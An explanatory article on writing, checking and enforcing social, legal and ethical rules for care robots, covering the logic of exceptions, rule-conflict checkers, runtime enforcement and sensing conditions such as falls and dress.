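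New exceptions can also create new duties. The robot needs some way to recognise distress, which is a hard problem. If it uses emotion recognition, the law may require it to tell the user, so Townsend and colleagues add a separate rule requiring this. Another of their rules requires the robot to close the curtains before dressing someone, unless the home is on the third floor or above. That exception would work well in a village but badly in a flat that faces a tower block.

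### What "unless" means

A programmer who receives the curtain rule in English has to decide exactly what it requires. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate rules of this kind into classical logic. They use three letters for what the robot senses: *a* (the user asks for the curtains to be open), *d* (the user is dressed) and *h* (the user is highly distressed). Three more stand for what it must do: *o* (open the curtains), *n* (not open them) and *s* (say why). The rule then becomes:

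(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". So if the user asks and is dressed, the robot must open the curtains. If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, it must leave them closed and say why. If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, it must open them.

Longer rules work the same way. The robot checks the exceptions in order until a condition fails, then gives the response attached to the last exception whose condition held.

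Most of the difficulty comes from the word "unless". Troquard and colleagues argue that it specifies what happens only when the exception is false. On their reading, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" suggests, but does not mean, that the robot keeps them closed if she is undressed. Their test is whether a speaker can take the suggestion back without contradiction. For example, somebody can say that Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, and then add that if she is in Rome she may join remotely. Specifying what happens when the exception is true requires adding the words "in which case".

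The difference matters when a rule has an exception that doesn't specify an alternative response. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must start dressing the user within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. If they are open, the rule no longer requires the robot to start, but it doesn't forbid the robot from dressing the user in front of the uncovered window, which the rule's writer presumably wanted to prevent.

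A rule with two exceptions creates a second ambiguity. Troquard and colleagues nest the exceptions, so the second counts only if the first is true. They note that one could also bracket the sentence the other way, so that the robot checks every exception and obeys the last one that is true, whether or not the earlier ones are. Calinescu and colleagues define their rule language in this second way.

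Both readings give the same result for the original curtain rule. They differ if someone swaps the exceptions, and the rule becomes "open the curtains, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case refuse and explain." The table covers cases where the user has asked for the curtains to be open.

| Undressed? | Highly distressed? | Original order (both readings) | Swapped order, nested | Swapped order, last true exception wins |
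|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Open | Open | Open |
| No | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Yes | No | Refuse and explain | Open | Refuse and explain |
| Yes | Yes | Open | Refuse and explain | Refuse and explain |

On either reading, swapping the exceptions makes the robot refuse to open the curtains for a user who is undressed and distressed, whom the second exception was meant to help. On the nested reading, the robot also opens the curtains when the user is undressed but calm, so it protects privacy only when the user is distressed.

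*Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) contains this kind of confusion. It uses a version of the curtain rule in which the robot warns a distressed user before opening the curtains. According to the text, the active exception is the last one whose condition holds, but the formula also requires every earlier condition to hold. If a user is distressed but fully dressed, a robot programmed from the text would warn her and then open the curtains, while one programmed from the formula would open them without warning. An unnecessary warning does no harm, but the same mistake in a rule about whom to telephone after a fall could matter a great deal.

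The nested reading also affects where a new exception can go. Townsend and colleagues suggest one for a room with the lights off at night, when opening the curtains would not expose anyone. If a designer adds it to the end of the rule, it has no effect, because it applies only to a user who is both undressed and highly distressed, and the robot already opens the curtains for her. The designer has to put it alongside distress instead, as "unless the user is highly distressed or the room is dark".

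### Learning a principle from cases

Townsend and colleagues build on work by Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. The Andersons also start from duties in Ross's tradition, but they ask ethicists for verdicts on particular cases and have a program look for a principle that fits those verdicts, instead of writing rules.

One of the Andersons' early programs addressed whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. This gave 18 possible cases. Given verdicts on four of them, the program found a principle that also settled the other 14. The principle was that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause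 any harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. The Andersons later put a principle of this kind into a Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminded people to take their medicine and decided when to tell a doctor about a refusal.

The program uses inductive logic programming to search for a general rule that covers all the choices the ethicists approved and none that they rejected. To find this rule, it compares the two options duty by duty. The curtains example illustrates this with invented scores. Each number is the score for refusing minus the score for opening.

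| Case | Privacy | Well-being | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed and calm | 0 | −1 | Open |
| Undressed and calm | +3 | −1 | Refuse |
| Undressed and highly distressed | +3 | −3 | Open |

One principle that fits all three verdicts is that the robot should refuse if refusing raises privacy by at least 1 point and lowers well-being by no more than 2. This accounts for distress without anyone having to write an exception for it. The principle may also handle the patient with claustrophobia better than the written rule. If someone has recorded that closed curtains make her panic, refusing her will score about −3 for well-being, and the robot will open them while she is still calm. The robot will also open the curtains if the room is dark, because refusing then gains nothing for privacy.

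However, the judgement that went into the exceptions now has to go into the scores. Somebody must decide to measure privacy and well-being, and to deduct three points for panic. The verdicts also don't fully determine the limits. A limit of 1 point for well-being would fit the three cases just as well as a limit of 2, so if a new case loses exactly 2 points, the answer depends on how the program chose between the limits, not on an ethicist's verdict.

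Townsend and colleagues' approach needs a group of people who can imagine situations in advance and say what should happen in each. The Andersons' approach needs experts to judge situations presented to them, which is usually easier, but the experts must also agree with one another, which may be no easier. Someone must also score every new situation the robot meets.

In a case nobody foresaw, a robot with a written rule follows whichever line happens to apply. If a second resident is undressing across the room, the robot will still open the curtains for a user who is dressed, because the rule mentions only the user. A robot with a learned principle will do the same if its privacy score covers only the user, since the case then looks identical to an ordinary request. Neither robot shows any sign of doubt. Ethicists would judge the two cases differently despite their identical scores, and designers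 could infer from this that a duty is missing or the scale is too coarse, but only if somebody shows the ethicists the second case.

### Whether people agree

Both methods depend on people reaching similar judgements. An online survey tested this with a story about Annie, a patient who does not want to take her medicine. The researchers acted as robot developers looking for rules that nearly everyone would accept. They recruited 304 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They kept the answers of 223 after removing some participants, including those who failed a check question or did not appear to be in the United States.

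Respondents considered eight conditions, from a mild vision problem to acute schizophrenia, that Annie might develop without the medicine. For each, they chose which of 12 robot actions were permissible. Six actions affected her privacy, ranging from telling nobody to texting people on a list she could not change. The other six affected her autonomy, ranging from accepting her decision to holding her down to give her the medicine.

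The respondents also ranked the actions by how badly they violated privacy or autonomy. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.64 for autonomy but only 0.37 for privacy. When the researchers corrected for differences over how invasive an action was, respondents agreed no more on whether to allow it, so those differences did not explain the disagreement.

For about half of the combinations of action and condition, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer. The researchers drew five rules from these answers. The robot should always repeat its request and never restrain the patient. It should not limit what she can do if her condition is one of the milder ones. If her condition is severe, it should record the refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts. If she has acute schizophrenia, it should always take some action.

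The researchers found this promising, but 75% agreement on a yes-or-no question is only halfway between an even split and unanimity. The clearest rules, such as not holding the patient down, are ones a designer could have guessed. People disagreed about harder matters, including whether the robot should tell anyone about a refusal when the condition is mild. The respondents had a median age of 34 and few worked in health care, so the survey provides little evidence of what older patients or their carers would accept.

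The researchers suspected that people had imagined different robots, and expected more agreement about a real robot in a known setting. Landuyt (2026) offers some evidence on this in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology. Landuyt followed a Dutch company that was programming a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with arms, to move through the corridors of hospitals and care homes.

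The thesis reports interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers, but its methods chapter describes formal interviews with only four engineers. Care staff's views came from another project's interviews, which Landuyt observed, and from questions staff were asked while the robot was on site. The evidence about engineers is therefore more systematic than the evidence about nurses.

The engineers and nurses used the same words for different things. To the engineers, attentiveness meant that a sensor detects a patient leaving the bed, while to the nurses it meant reading a patient's body and noticing what she needs. Responsiveness meant a click or a light to the engineers, but the nurses wanted the patient to feel heard. The engineers saw a friendly exchange as a pleasant extra, while one nurse preferred care "with the coffee included". Such a group could quickly agree that a robot should be attentive,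 but then disagree about which proxies to use for attentiveness.

Landuyt later showed people videos of two ways for the robot to move. One used standard navigation software, and the other gave way to people earlier and more smoothly. Landuyt concluded that hospital staff preferred the standard version and people from care homes preferred the more yielding one, and that no single rule would therefore suit both. The thesis reports 20 participants but lists individual choices for only 16, and those choices do not support the conclusion about care homes. Of the seven people from care homes, three chose the yielding robot for a busy hallway and one chose it for a narrow passage.

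Across all settings, the 16 participants agreed more than the thesis suggests. Twelve preferred the standard robot in the busy hallway and 14 in the narrow passage, but 14 preferred the yielding robot when a nurse was rushing to an emergency. The sample is very small, and choosing between two videos is much easier than writing a rule. Still, the result fits the survey researchers' guess that people agree more readily about a particular robot in a particular corridor than about a hypothetical one. It may also be a reason to show stakeholders how a robot behaves before they spend long on definitions.

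Software can contain trade-offs that nobody has discussed. In the yielding robot's code, Landuyt found two fixed weights: 11 for passing people consistently on one side and 2 for making progress towards the destination. Landuyt interprets this as valuing politeness five and a half times as much as efficiency. That is probably too literal, since the two quantities may not be on the same scale, but the weights did affect how the robot treated people, and users could not adjust them in the software's settings.

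The SLEEC researchers do not assume that everyone will agree. Townsend and colleagues say that discussion can expose deeper disagreement than people expected, and that the group should then identify the conflict and adopt a policy for living with it. They think consultation makes the rules legitimate even without consensus. Calinescu and colleagues are stricter, and list disagreement among stakeholders as a possible reason to cancel a robot altogether. They consider cancellation a good outcome if the robot might otherwise violate people's norms. A policy would probably be enough for a robot that opens curtains, but cancelling looks more reasonable when the dispute is about whether a machine may physically hold someone back.

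### When the list is long enough

Even a group that agrees on every exception it can think of will miss some. Townsend and colleagues concede that no usable rule could list every relevant circumstance, and they cite Horty's observation that nobody has ever produced a satisfactory rule of this kind. They also quote Alan Turing, who thought it impossible to write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance.

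They reply that they want a short list of principles that people can keep specifying as new situations come up, with a process for adding exceptions, and that they never aimed for completeness. Other philosophers, such as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, hold that a principle can be complete if it refers to all its exceptions in general terms. But a robot would gain little from a rule with the exception "unless there is some good reason not to", because someone would still have to tell it what the good reasons are.

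Townsend and colleagues suggest ending the process when further work would not increase anyone's confidence in the rule. This test is practical, but it measures the group's confidence rather than how many situations the rule covers. A group in which nobody has met a claustrophobic patient could quickly become confident in a rule that overlooks such patients. Calinescu and colleagues list deciding when a set of rules is sufficient as an open problem, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop. Software can find some of the gaps. Feng and colleagues' tool helped find 62 problems in 233 rules from nine projects.

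Calinescu and colleagues give an example of how easily a rule can miss an important case. Their robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but must not call if the person does not assent. The exception protects people who have slipped, feel fine and do not want an ambulance. But an unconscious person cannot assent either, so the robot would not call for help.

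The corrected rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability to ask whether she is all right and recognise an answer. Calinescu and colleagues also shorten the ban to one minute so that it cannot block a call about a fire. After that minute, the rule neither requires a call nor forbids one, so the robot has no instruction to follow if a woman says no and is still on the floor ten minutes later.

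## Checking the rules and making a robot follow them

ALMI is a research project that adapted the TIAGo robot to help someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook a simple pasta dish, and to call for help after a fall or a fire. Anyone who pictures an unconscious person can see the fault in its rule about calling for help after a fall. Most faults are harder to find by reading, because they arise when two or three sensible rules apply at the same time. ALMI has 39 rules, which make 741 pairs even before considering the order of events. Researchers therefore use software to search a set of rules for faults, and then to check that a robot obeys the corrected rules.

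### Four kinds of fault

Feng and colleagues define faults in terms of traces. A trace is a list of events in one possible history, with the time of each event and the sensor readings at that time. A rule set permits every trace that breaks none of its rules. Designers can then compare the traces the rules permit with the ones they want.

A conflict between rules leaves the robot with no permitted way to continue. Some rules always conflict, such as a rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and a rule to keep them closed for 40 minutes after the request. A situational conflict arises only when particular events happen in a particular order, so people reading the rules easily miss it.

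A rule is redundant if removing it doesn't change what the robot may do. Suppose a robot must give a signal as soon as a user asks for the curtains to be opened, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Another rule that requires it to open them within 30 minutes of the request is redundant. If somebody later changes the 20 minutes to 40, the 30-minute rule becomes the stricter limit, perhaps without anyone noticing.

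Rules are over-restrictive if they prevent the robot from doing its job. For example, one rule might require a robot to call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall, and another might require it to leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The robot must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay with the user for half an hour, even if the designers wanted it to.

Rules are insufficient if they permit something the designers wanted to prevent. The original curtain rule was insufficient to protect privacy because it had no exception for an undressed user.

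### How software finds the faults

A satisfiability checker takes a list of statements and either finds an example that makes them all true or proves that none exists. Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and adds a statement that depends on the fault it is checking for.

| Fault | What the checker receives | Result that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that always conflicts | All the rules, plus "this rule's trigger occurs" | No trace exists |
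| Redundancy | All the other rules, plus "the robot breaks this one" | No trace exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | All the rules, plus something the robot needs to do | No trace exists |
| Insufficiency | All the rules, plus something the robot should never do | A trace exists |

When a trace exists, the tool prints it as a short account of events and their times that a lawyer or a nurse can read. When none exists, it highlights the words in the rules that the proof depended on.

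Situational conflicts are harder to find, because the tool must find a history after which every possible continuation breaks a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC uses a shortcut that relies on every time limit covering one unbroken stretch of time. It looks for a moment when the periods in which the robot must not act completely cover the period in which it must. Any conflict it finds this way is real, but it misses some indirect conflicts, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

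A model checker explores, step by step, every state that a described process can reach. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) turn each rule into a small process that waits for its trigger, reads the relevant conditions at once, monitors the response and then starts again. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time.

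In this notation, an order to act within two minutes becomes a deadline, after which no tock can occur until the robot has acted. An order not to act for four minutes becomes a wait, during which only tocks can occur. If the deadline arrives during the wait, neither the action nor the next tock is possible, so the combined process is stuck. The checker can then list the steps that led to this point.

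This method compares rules two at a time, so it would miss the redundancy in the curtain example, which involves three. Its advantage is that engineers can describe the robot's design in the same notation and check it against the same rules.

### A fall and a fire

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate a situational conflict with two of ALMI's rules:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
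- When there is a person on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

The rule language requires a time limit on every ban, so that no rule disables an action permanently.

Suppose a woman falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute *a*. Her refusal bars the robot from making a call from minute 0 to minute 4, but the fire rule requires a call between minute *a* and minute *a* + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if the second period lies entirely within the first. This happens when *a* + 2 ≤ 4, so the rules clash if the alarm sounds no more than two minutes after the fall.

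| Alarm sounds at minute | Fire rule requires a call by minute | Refusal bars a call until minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | Clash |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Clash |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Clash if the ban includes its last instant |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | The robot can call, but only after waiting a minute |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | The robot can call almost at once |

The two methods seem to differ over an alarm at exactly two minutes. Feng and colleagues count the last instant as part of the ban, while in Getir Yaman and colleagues' translation the wait is over by then. In their text, Calinescu and colleagues describe a three-minute ban and say that the rules clash if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. But their table of rules gives a four-minute ban, which produces a two-minute clash rather than the one-minute clash that a three-minute ban would produce.

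The rules can also clash if the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose the woman hurries towards the kitchen when she hears the alarm and trips 90 seconds after it sounds. If the robot has not called yet, it has 30 seconds left to do so, but her refusal now bars the call for four minutes. Calling as soon as the alarm sounded would avoid the problem, but the fire rule allows the robot to wait.

If the fire alarm sounds two and a half minutes after the fall, the rules do not conflict, because the robot can still call between minute 4 and minute 4½. But it has to let the fire burn for 90 seconds before calling. A conflict checker would not report this delay, even though nobody would want it, because it only looks for rules that the robot cannot obey.

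### Repairing the rule

Even without a fire, the original rule fails an unconscious person because she cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that in that case the robot could never call for help. Their table actually allows a call after the fourth minute but does not require one, so the robot could follow its rules without ever calling.

LEGOS-SLEEC classes this as over-restrictiveness because the rule prevents the robot from getting help in time. The checker can find the problem only if someone lists rescuing an unresponsive person as one of the robot's purposes. Someone must also specify that an unresponsive person cannot assent, since the rules treat responsiveness and assent as unrelated readings.

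The published repair limits the ban to responsive people and to one minute, so an unconscious person gets a call within four minutes. The shorter ban also removes the clash with an alarm that sounds after the fall, because the ban ends before the alarm's two-minute deadline, as would any ban shorter than two minutes. But shortening the ban cannot remove the clash with an alarm that sounded almost two minutes before the fall.

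The shorter ban weakens the protection for a conscious person's refusal after every fall, although very few falls coincide with a fire. Even if she means her refusal, the robot is allowed to call an ambulance after 60 seconds. Draper and Sorell thought that some falls justify a call the user does not want. A designer who agrees should specify which falls, since the repaired rule permits the call only because a timer has run out.

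An alternative is to split "call emergency support" into two actions, calling the fire service and calling an ambulance. The original rules clash because they treat these as one action, and the woman refused only the ambulance. The smoke alarm would then trigger a call to the fire service, and her refusal would bar only the call for an ambulance. The ban could stay at four minutes, after which the robot would ask her again and call an ambulance if she did not answer.

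| Situation | Original rule | Published repair | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses, no fire | No call for 4 minutes, then no instruction | No call for 1 minute, then no instruction | No ambulance for 4 minutes, then the robot asks again |
| She is unconscious, no fire | No call for 4 minutes, then no instruction | Call within 4 minutes | Ambulance if she does not answer |
| She refuses, alarm 30 seconds later | Clash | Call after minute 1 and by minute 2½ | Fire service by minute 2½, with no need to wait |
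| Alarm, then a fall and refusal 90 seconds later | Clash if the robot has not called | Clash if the robot has not called | Fire service within the original 2 minutes |

Separate calls also have a drawback. If the woman refuses help and then loses consciousness a minute later, the robot will not detect this until it asks again. With a shorter ban, the robot would detect it sooner but would have to question her more often.

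The alternative also requires two numbers to call. If a single alarm centre handles everything, the designer has to give the fire rule priority over the refusal. Calinescu and colleagues describe a similar priority in the robot's software, where a smoke alarm overrides the ban. With that priority, the designer doesn't need to shorten the ban to allow for a fire. However, the rule language that Feng and colleagues set out cannot express priorities between rules, so a checker would still report a conflict that the software had already resolved.

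None of these versions works if the robot reads the conditions too early. Both checking methods read them at the trigger, which here is when the robot detects a person on the floor, before it has asked her anything. If it records her as unresponsive until she speaks, the repaired rule commits it to calling, even if she says ten seconds later that she is fine. A better trigger would be the end of a short conversation, with silence counting as one possible answer.

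### What the checker found in nine projects

In 2024, Feng and colleagues reported a test of LEGOS-SLEEC on nine projects, including ALMI as well as a dressing robot, a driverless car and a system for directing patients through an emergency department. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers worked in small teams to write 233 rules. They reviewed the rules by hand before anyone ran the tool, which then took less than a minute per project on a laptop.

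The tool found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 gaps that the teams accepted as genuine. These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The teams dismissed six other warnings as spurious. They sometimes debated whether a gap was genuine, for example whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors tracking their health.

| | ALMI | Dressing robot |
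|---|---|---|
| Rules | 39 | 31 |
| Exceptions | 8 | 39 |
| Situational conflicts | 3 | 1 |
| Genuine gaps | 1 | 1 |
| Spurious warnings of gaps | 1 | 3 |

The dressing robot's rules had almost five times as many exceptions as ALMI's but fewer conflicts, so exceptions do not necessarily make rules inconsistent. The tool found no over-restrictive rules in ALMI, possibly because the rules were different at the time or because nobody had listed rescuing an unconscious person as a purpose.

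These results are good evidence that the tool finds faults careful readers miss, since the teams had already checked the rules themselves. Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions in its project, which helps explain why people overlooked it. The results are much weaker evidence of how many faults the tool misses, because the researchers had no full list of faults to compare with.

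Everyone who wrote the rules was also a co-author of the paper, although the researchers kept them separate from the tool's developers. The study had no control group using another method. The teams resolved 60% of problems by adding rules and 10% by deleting them, so a repaired rule set tends to be longer and needs checking again.

The 2024 paper lists ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) as "deployed", but Calinescu and colleagues call it a prototype and show it responding to a simulated fall. The ALMI page in the Normative Requirements Repository, an online collection of rule sets, gives its stage as deployed, simulation and modelling. "Deployed" probably means that the software ran on a real robot, not that anyone relied on it at home.

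### Checking the robot's design

Even faultless rules have no effect unless the robot follows them. One way to check that it does is to model the robot's control software and compare everything the model can do with the rules. Engineers draw the model in RoboChart, a diagram notation that shows the robot's states, what moves it from one to another and how long each step may take. Software translates the diagram into the same timed notation as the rules, and the model checker searches for a trace that the robot can produce but the rules forbid.

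Calinescu and colleagues give an example in which engineers mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produces a trace in which it is mealtime and the user is not busy, so the robot tells her and goes to fetch the ingredients. She falls, but the robot continues fetching for three minutes before abandoning the task. It takes another two minutes to register her assent and call for help. The call therefore comes five minutes after the fall, when the rule allows only four.

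Ordinary tests could easily miss this mistake because the delay appears only if the tester falls while the robot is fetching something. If the robot is idle, it responds immediately. The model checker covers both situations because it explores every case in the model. Once the engineers have corrected the design, other tools can generate code from it, which reduces the risk that a programmer will reintroduce the delay when writing code by hand.

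The comparison has to treat sensor readings differently from actions. A rule that applies when a room is too hot does not require the robot to have its own thermometer, since it might get the temperature from the heating system. Calinescu and colleagues explain that they had to develop a new method because standard ways of comparing a design with its requirements cannot make this distinction.

Getir Yaman and colleagues applied their method to a dressing robot and a firefighting drone. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) is a tutorial on the process for engineers and also uses a dressing robot.

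### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

Another approach is to watch the robot as it works and intervene when a rule applies. Engineers call this runtime enforcement. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a system of this kind called SLEEC@run.time. It runs alongside the robot's own software in a loop with four steps:

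1. It monitors the robot's sensors and converts the readings into the conditions used in the rules. For example, a temperature of 26°C or more becomes "too warm".
2. It analyses which rules apply, by running them as a program.
3. It plans a response by selecting the actions the rules require.
4. It executes the response by sending the robot a list of tasks, which take priority over whatever the robot had planned.

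The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. The robot leads exercises, delivers meals and receives data from each patient's smartwatch. Under one rule, it must share a patient's medical data with someone who asks, unless the patient has not consented or the person is not authorised, in which case it refuses and explains why.

Four academics reviewed the rules in one-to-one interviews, and the researchers revised them after each interview. All four worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. The interviews led to a new rule about patients who complain of tiredness. Two reviewers thought that refusing to share data without consent protects the patient's autonomy, but the researchers sided with a third, who argued that it reflects a legal requirement. The panel included no patients or nurses,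 who might have raised more practical objections.

To test the system, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each. SLEEC@run.time chose the correct action every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average, and 99% of responses arrived within 93 milliseconds. The conditions were simulated, a small wheeled robot stood in for the humanoid, and the rules ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi.

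The researchers also tested artificial rule sets of up to 1,200 clauses, counting each basic rule and each exception as one. Doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the time it took to run the rules, but running about 300 clauses still took under 300 milliseconds. ALMI has 47 clauses and the dressing robot has 70, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for either.

The perfect score shows that the system follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. The mealtime rule is an example. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds her. The rule then has three exceptions, in this order:

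- If she is asleep, the robot wakes her gently, and alerts a nurse if this does not work within five minutes.
- If she is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the robot lets her sleep and informs a nurse.
- If she is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, the robot alerts a nurse.

SLEEC@run.time uses the nested reading of "unless", so each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. Under this rule, the robot therefore alerts a nurse about the risk of hypoglycaemia only if the patient is in REM sleep. If she is awake and at the same risk, it just reminds her to eat. Another part of the robot's software might still alert staff, since the smartwatch also monitors glucose.

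The rule for starting an exercise session has a simpler mistake, at least as printed. If the patient values privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. But under a final exception, the robot does nothing if it has not already asked, so it would never ask. Random tests cannot reveal either problem, because the expected answers come from the same rules.

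The researchers also ran one rule, about exercise, on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI showed the next exercise or asked the user how to continue, as the rule required. The version on ARI does not yet support time limits, so it could not enforce this rule's one-minute rest between exercises or ALMI's rules about falls and fires, which depend on deadlines.

The response times also leave out part of the delay. They measure how long an instruction takes to reach the robot, but the robot must then reach a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing. A robot carrying a pan of boiling water, for example, has to put it down first. This could cause the same kind of delay as in the model checker's example, even if the instruction arrives in a tenth of a second.

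Runtime enforcement lets staff change the rules without rebuilding the robot's software. SLEEC@run.time can load new rules while the robot is working, which would be useful if a patient's diet changed. But a new rule may conflict with an old one, so somebody should run the checks again before loading it.

### From the model to the home

A proof about a model applies to a home only if the model describes the robot and the home accurately. The checker covers every sequence of events that the model allows, but engineers decide which events to include. If they leave out visitors, the proof applies only to a home without visitors. The University of York describes homes as "messy, unpredictable" places where people rearrange the furniture and leave things in unexpected places. The Normative Requirements Repository notes that ALMI's robot has to cope with a user who stops cooking to answer the phone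 or accidentally turns off the light. Engineers can add such events to the model only if they think of them.

A proof also assumes that the sensor readings are correct. If the robot mistakes a woman doing yoga for someone who has fallen, it can follow the fall rule and still make an unnecessary call. If a smoke detector has a flat battery, the alarm never sounds, so the robot can fail to report a kitchen fire without breaking the rule about calling within two minutes.

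Events in the model may also mean less than their names suggest. "Call emergency support" happens when the robot places the call, whether or not anyone answers. The rule language lets designers specify a fallback if the robot fails to complete an action in time, such as sounding a loud alarm when it cannot get a connection, but ALMI's published rules for falls and fires don't include one.

No proof can show that the rules are right. A checker can show that the robot always calls within four minutes, but not that four minutes is soon enough for someone who has stopped breathing. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) says that verification depends on precise, consistent and complete requirements, and that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as a requirement. SLEEC@run.time uses the logic of Troquard and colleagues, who say that an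 ethical review of the whole system remains essential. For a care robot, the reviewers should include people who have fallen and had to wait for help.

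## Recognising the situation a rule describes

Even a correct rule fails if the robot misreads the scene. The rules discussed so far depend on conditions such as "person on the floor", "undressed" and "highly distressed". Software has to infer these from simpler measurements, such as acceleration or heat, because no sensor measures them directly.

### Falls

Official definitions of a fall differ, so a sensor could record the same movement in two places and only one would count it as a fall. The *LCDS Manual Version 5.1 Errata Change Table*, written by the US Medicare agency (CMS) for long-term care hospitals, defines a fall as an unintentional change in position that ends on the floor or the next lower surface, such as a chair. It also counts a fall that somebody stops in time, but not being pushed over by another patient. In US nursing homes, being pushed over has counted since October 2025,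 according to AAPACN's *MDS Changes At-a-Glance* (2025).

A wearable fall detector measures acceleration, which does not show whether the wearer meant to go down. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, tested detectors that ignore any movement whose acceleration peaks below 1.4 times that of gravity. Such detectors may miss a frail woman who slides slowly off her bed.

Slow slides are hard for people to judge too. Jones, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Video Fall Detection for Assisted Living Residents with Dementia*, trained four researchers to recognise falls and showed them 100 clips of residents on the ground. The researchers identified 41 of the 50 falls and wrongly labelled three other clips as falls. They were always right when the resident had been standing, squatting or kneeling, but had difficulty when someone came down slowly from a bed.

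ALMI's rule about calling for help refers to a person being on the floor, not to a fall. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) argues that carers often need to know that someone is lying there, rather than exactly how they got there. A fall detector may miss a person who is already down. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to look for falls in thermal-camera clips. It flagged none of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor after a fall.

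### Scoring "undressed"

The curtain rule requires the robot to know whether its user is undressed. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, handle this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The user scores each category of clothing by how far it makes her feel dressed:

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Dresses | 1 |
| Sleepwear, such as a nightgown | 0.8 |
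| Bottoms, such as trousers or a skirt | 0.5 |
| Tops, such as a T-shirt | 0.4 |
| Others, such as socks, a hat, a belt or a tie | 0.1 |
| Accessories, such as a watch | 0 |

She also sets a threshold, here 0.8. The robot takes the highest score in each category she is wearing and adds these together. She is dressed if

Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j) ≥ 0.8

where s(i, j) is the score of garment j in category i. A T-shirt and trousers give 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so she is dressed. A second T-shirt adds nothing because only the highest score in a category counts.

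The paper's pseudocode, which sets out the calculation step by step, gives a different answer. It first adds the highest score, the 0.5 for the trousers, to a running total but doesn't remove the trousers from the list. On the second pass it finds the 0.5 again, treats it as a duplicate and deletes it. The loop makes only as many passes as there are garments, so it ends with a total of 0.5 and classes her as undressed.

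| Clothes | Equation | Printed pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Nightgown | 0.8, dressed | Dressed |
| T-shirt and trousers | 0.9, dressed | Undressed |
| T-shirt, trousers and a watch | 0.9, dressed | Dressed |
| Trousers and socks | 0.6, undressed | Undressed |

Putting on a watch makes her count as dressed because it gives the loop a third pass, which adds the T-shirt. This trace assumes that every pass searches all the remaining garments. The notation could also mean that each pass searches a shorter part of the list, in which case the answer depends on whether the T-shirt or the trousers come first.

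The pseudocode also discards equal scores. If she gives tops and bottoms 0.5 each, the equation yields 1.0, but the pseudocode counts 0.5 only once. Both faults would make the robot tell a dressed woman that it cannot open her curtains because she is undressed. A programmer could fix them by going through the categories one at a time.

The score also depends on how clothes are grouped into categories. In another example, Assadi and Inverardi give a sock 0.12 and a hat 0.11 and add the two, although their list puts both under "others". If such items count separately, a man wearing a shirt, tie, belt, hat and one sock but no trousers scores 0.83, which is high enough for the robot to open the curtains.

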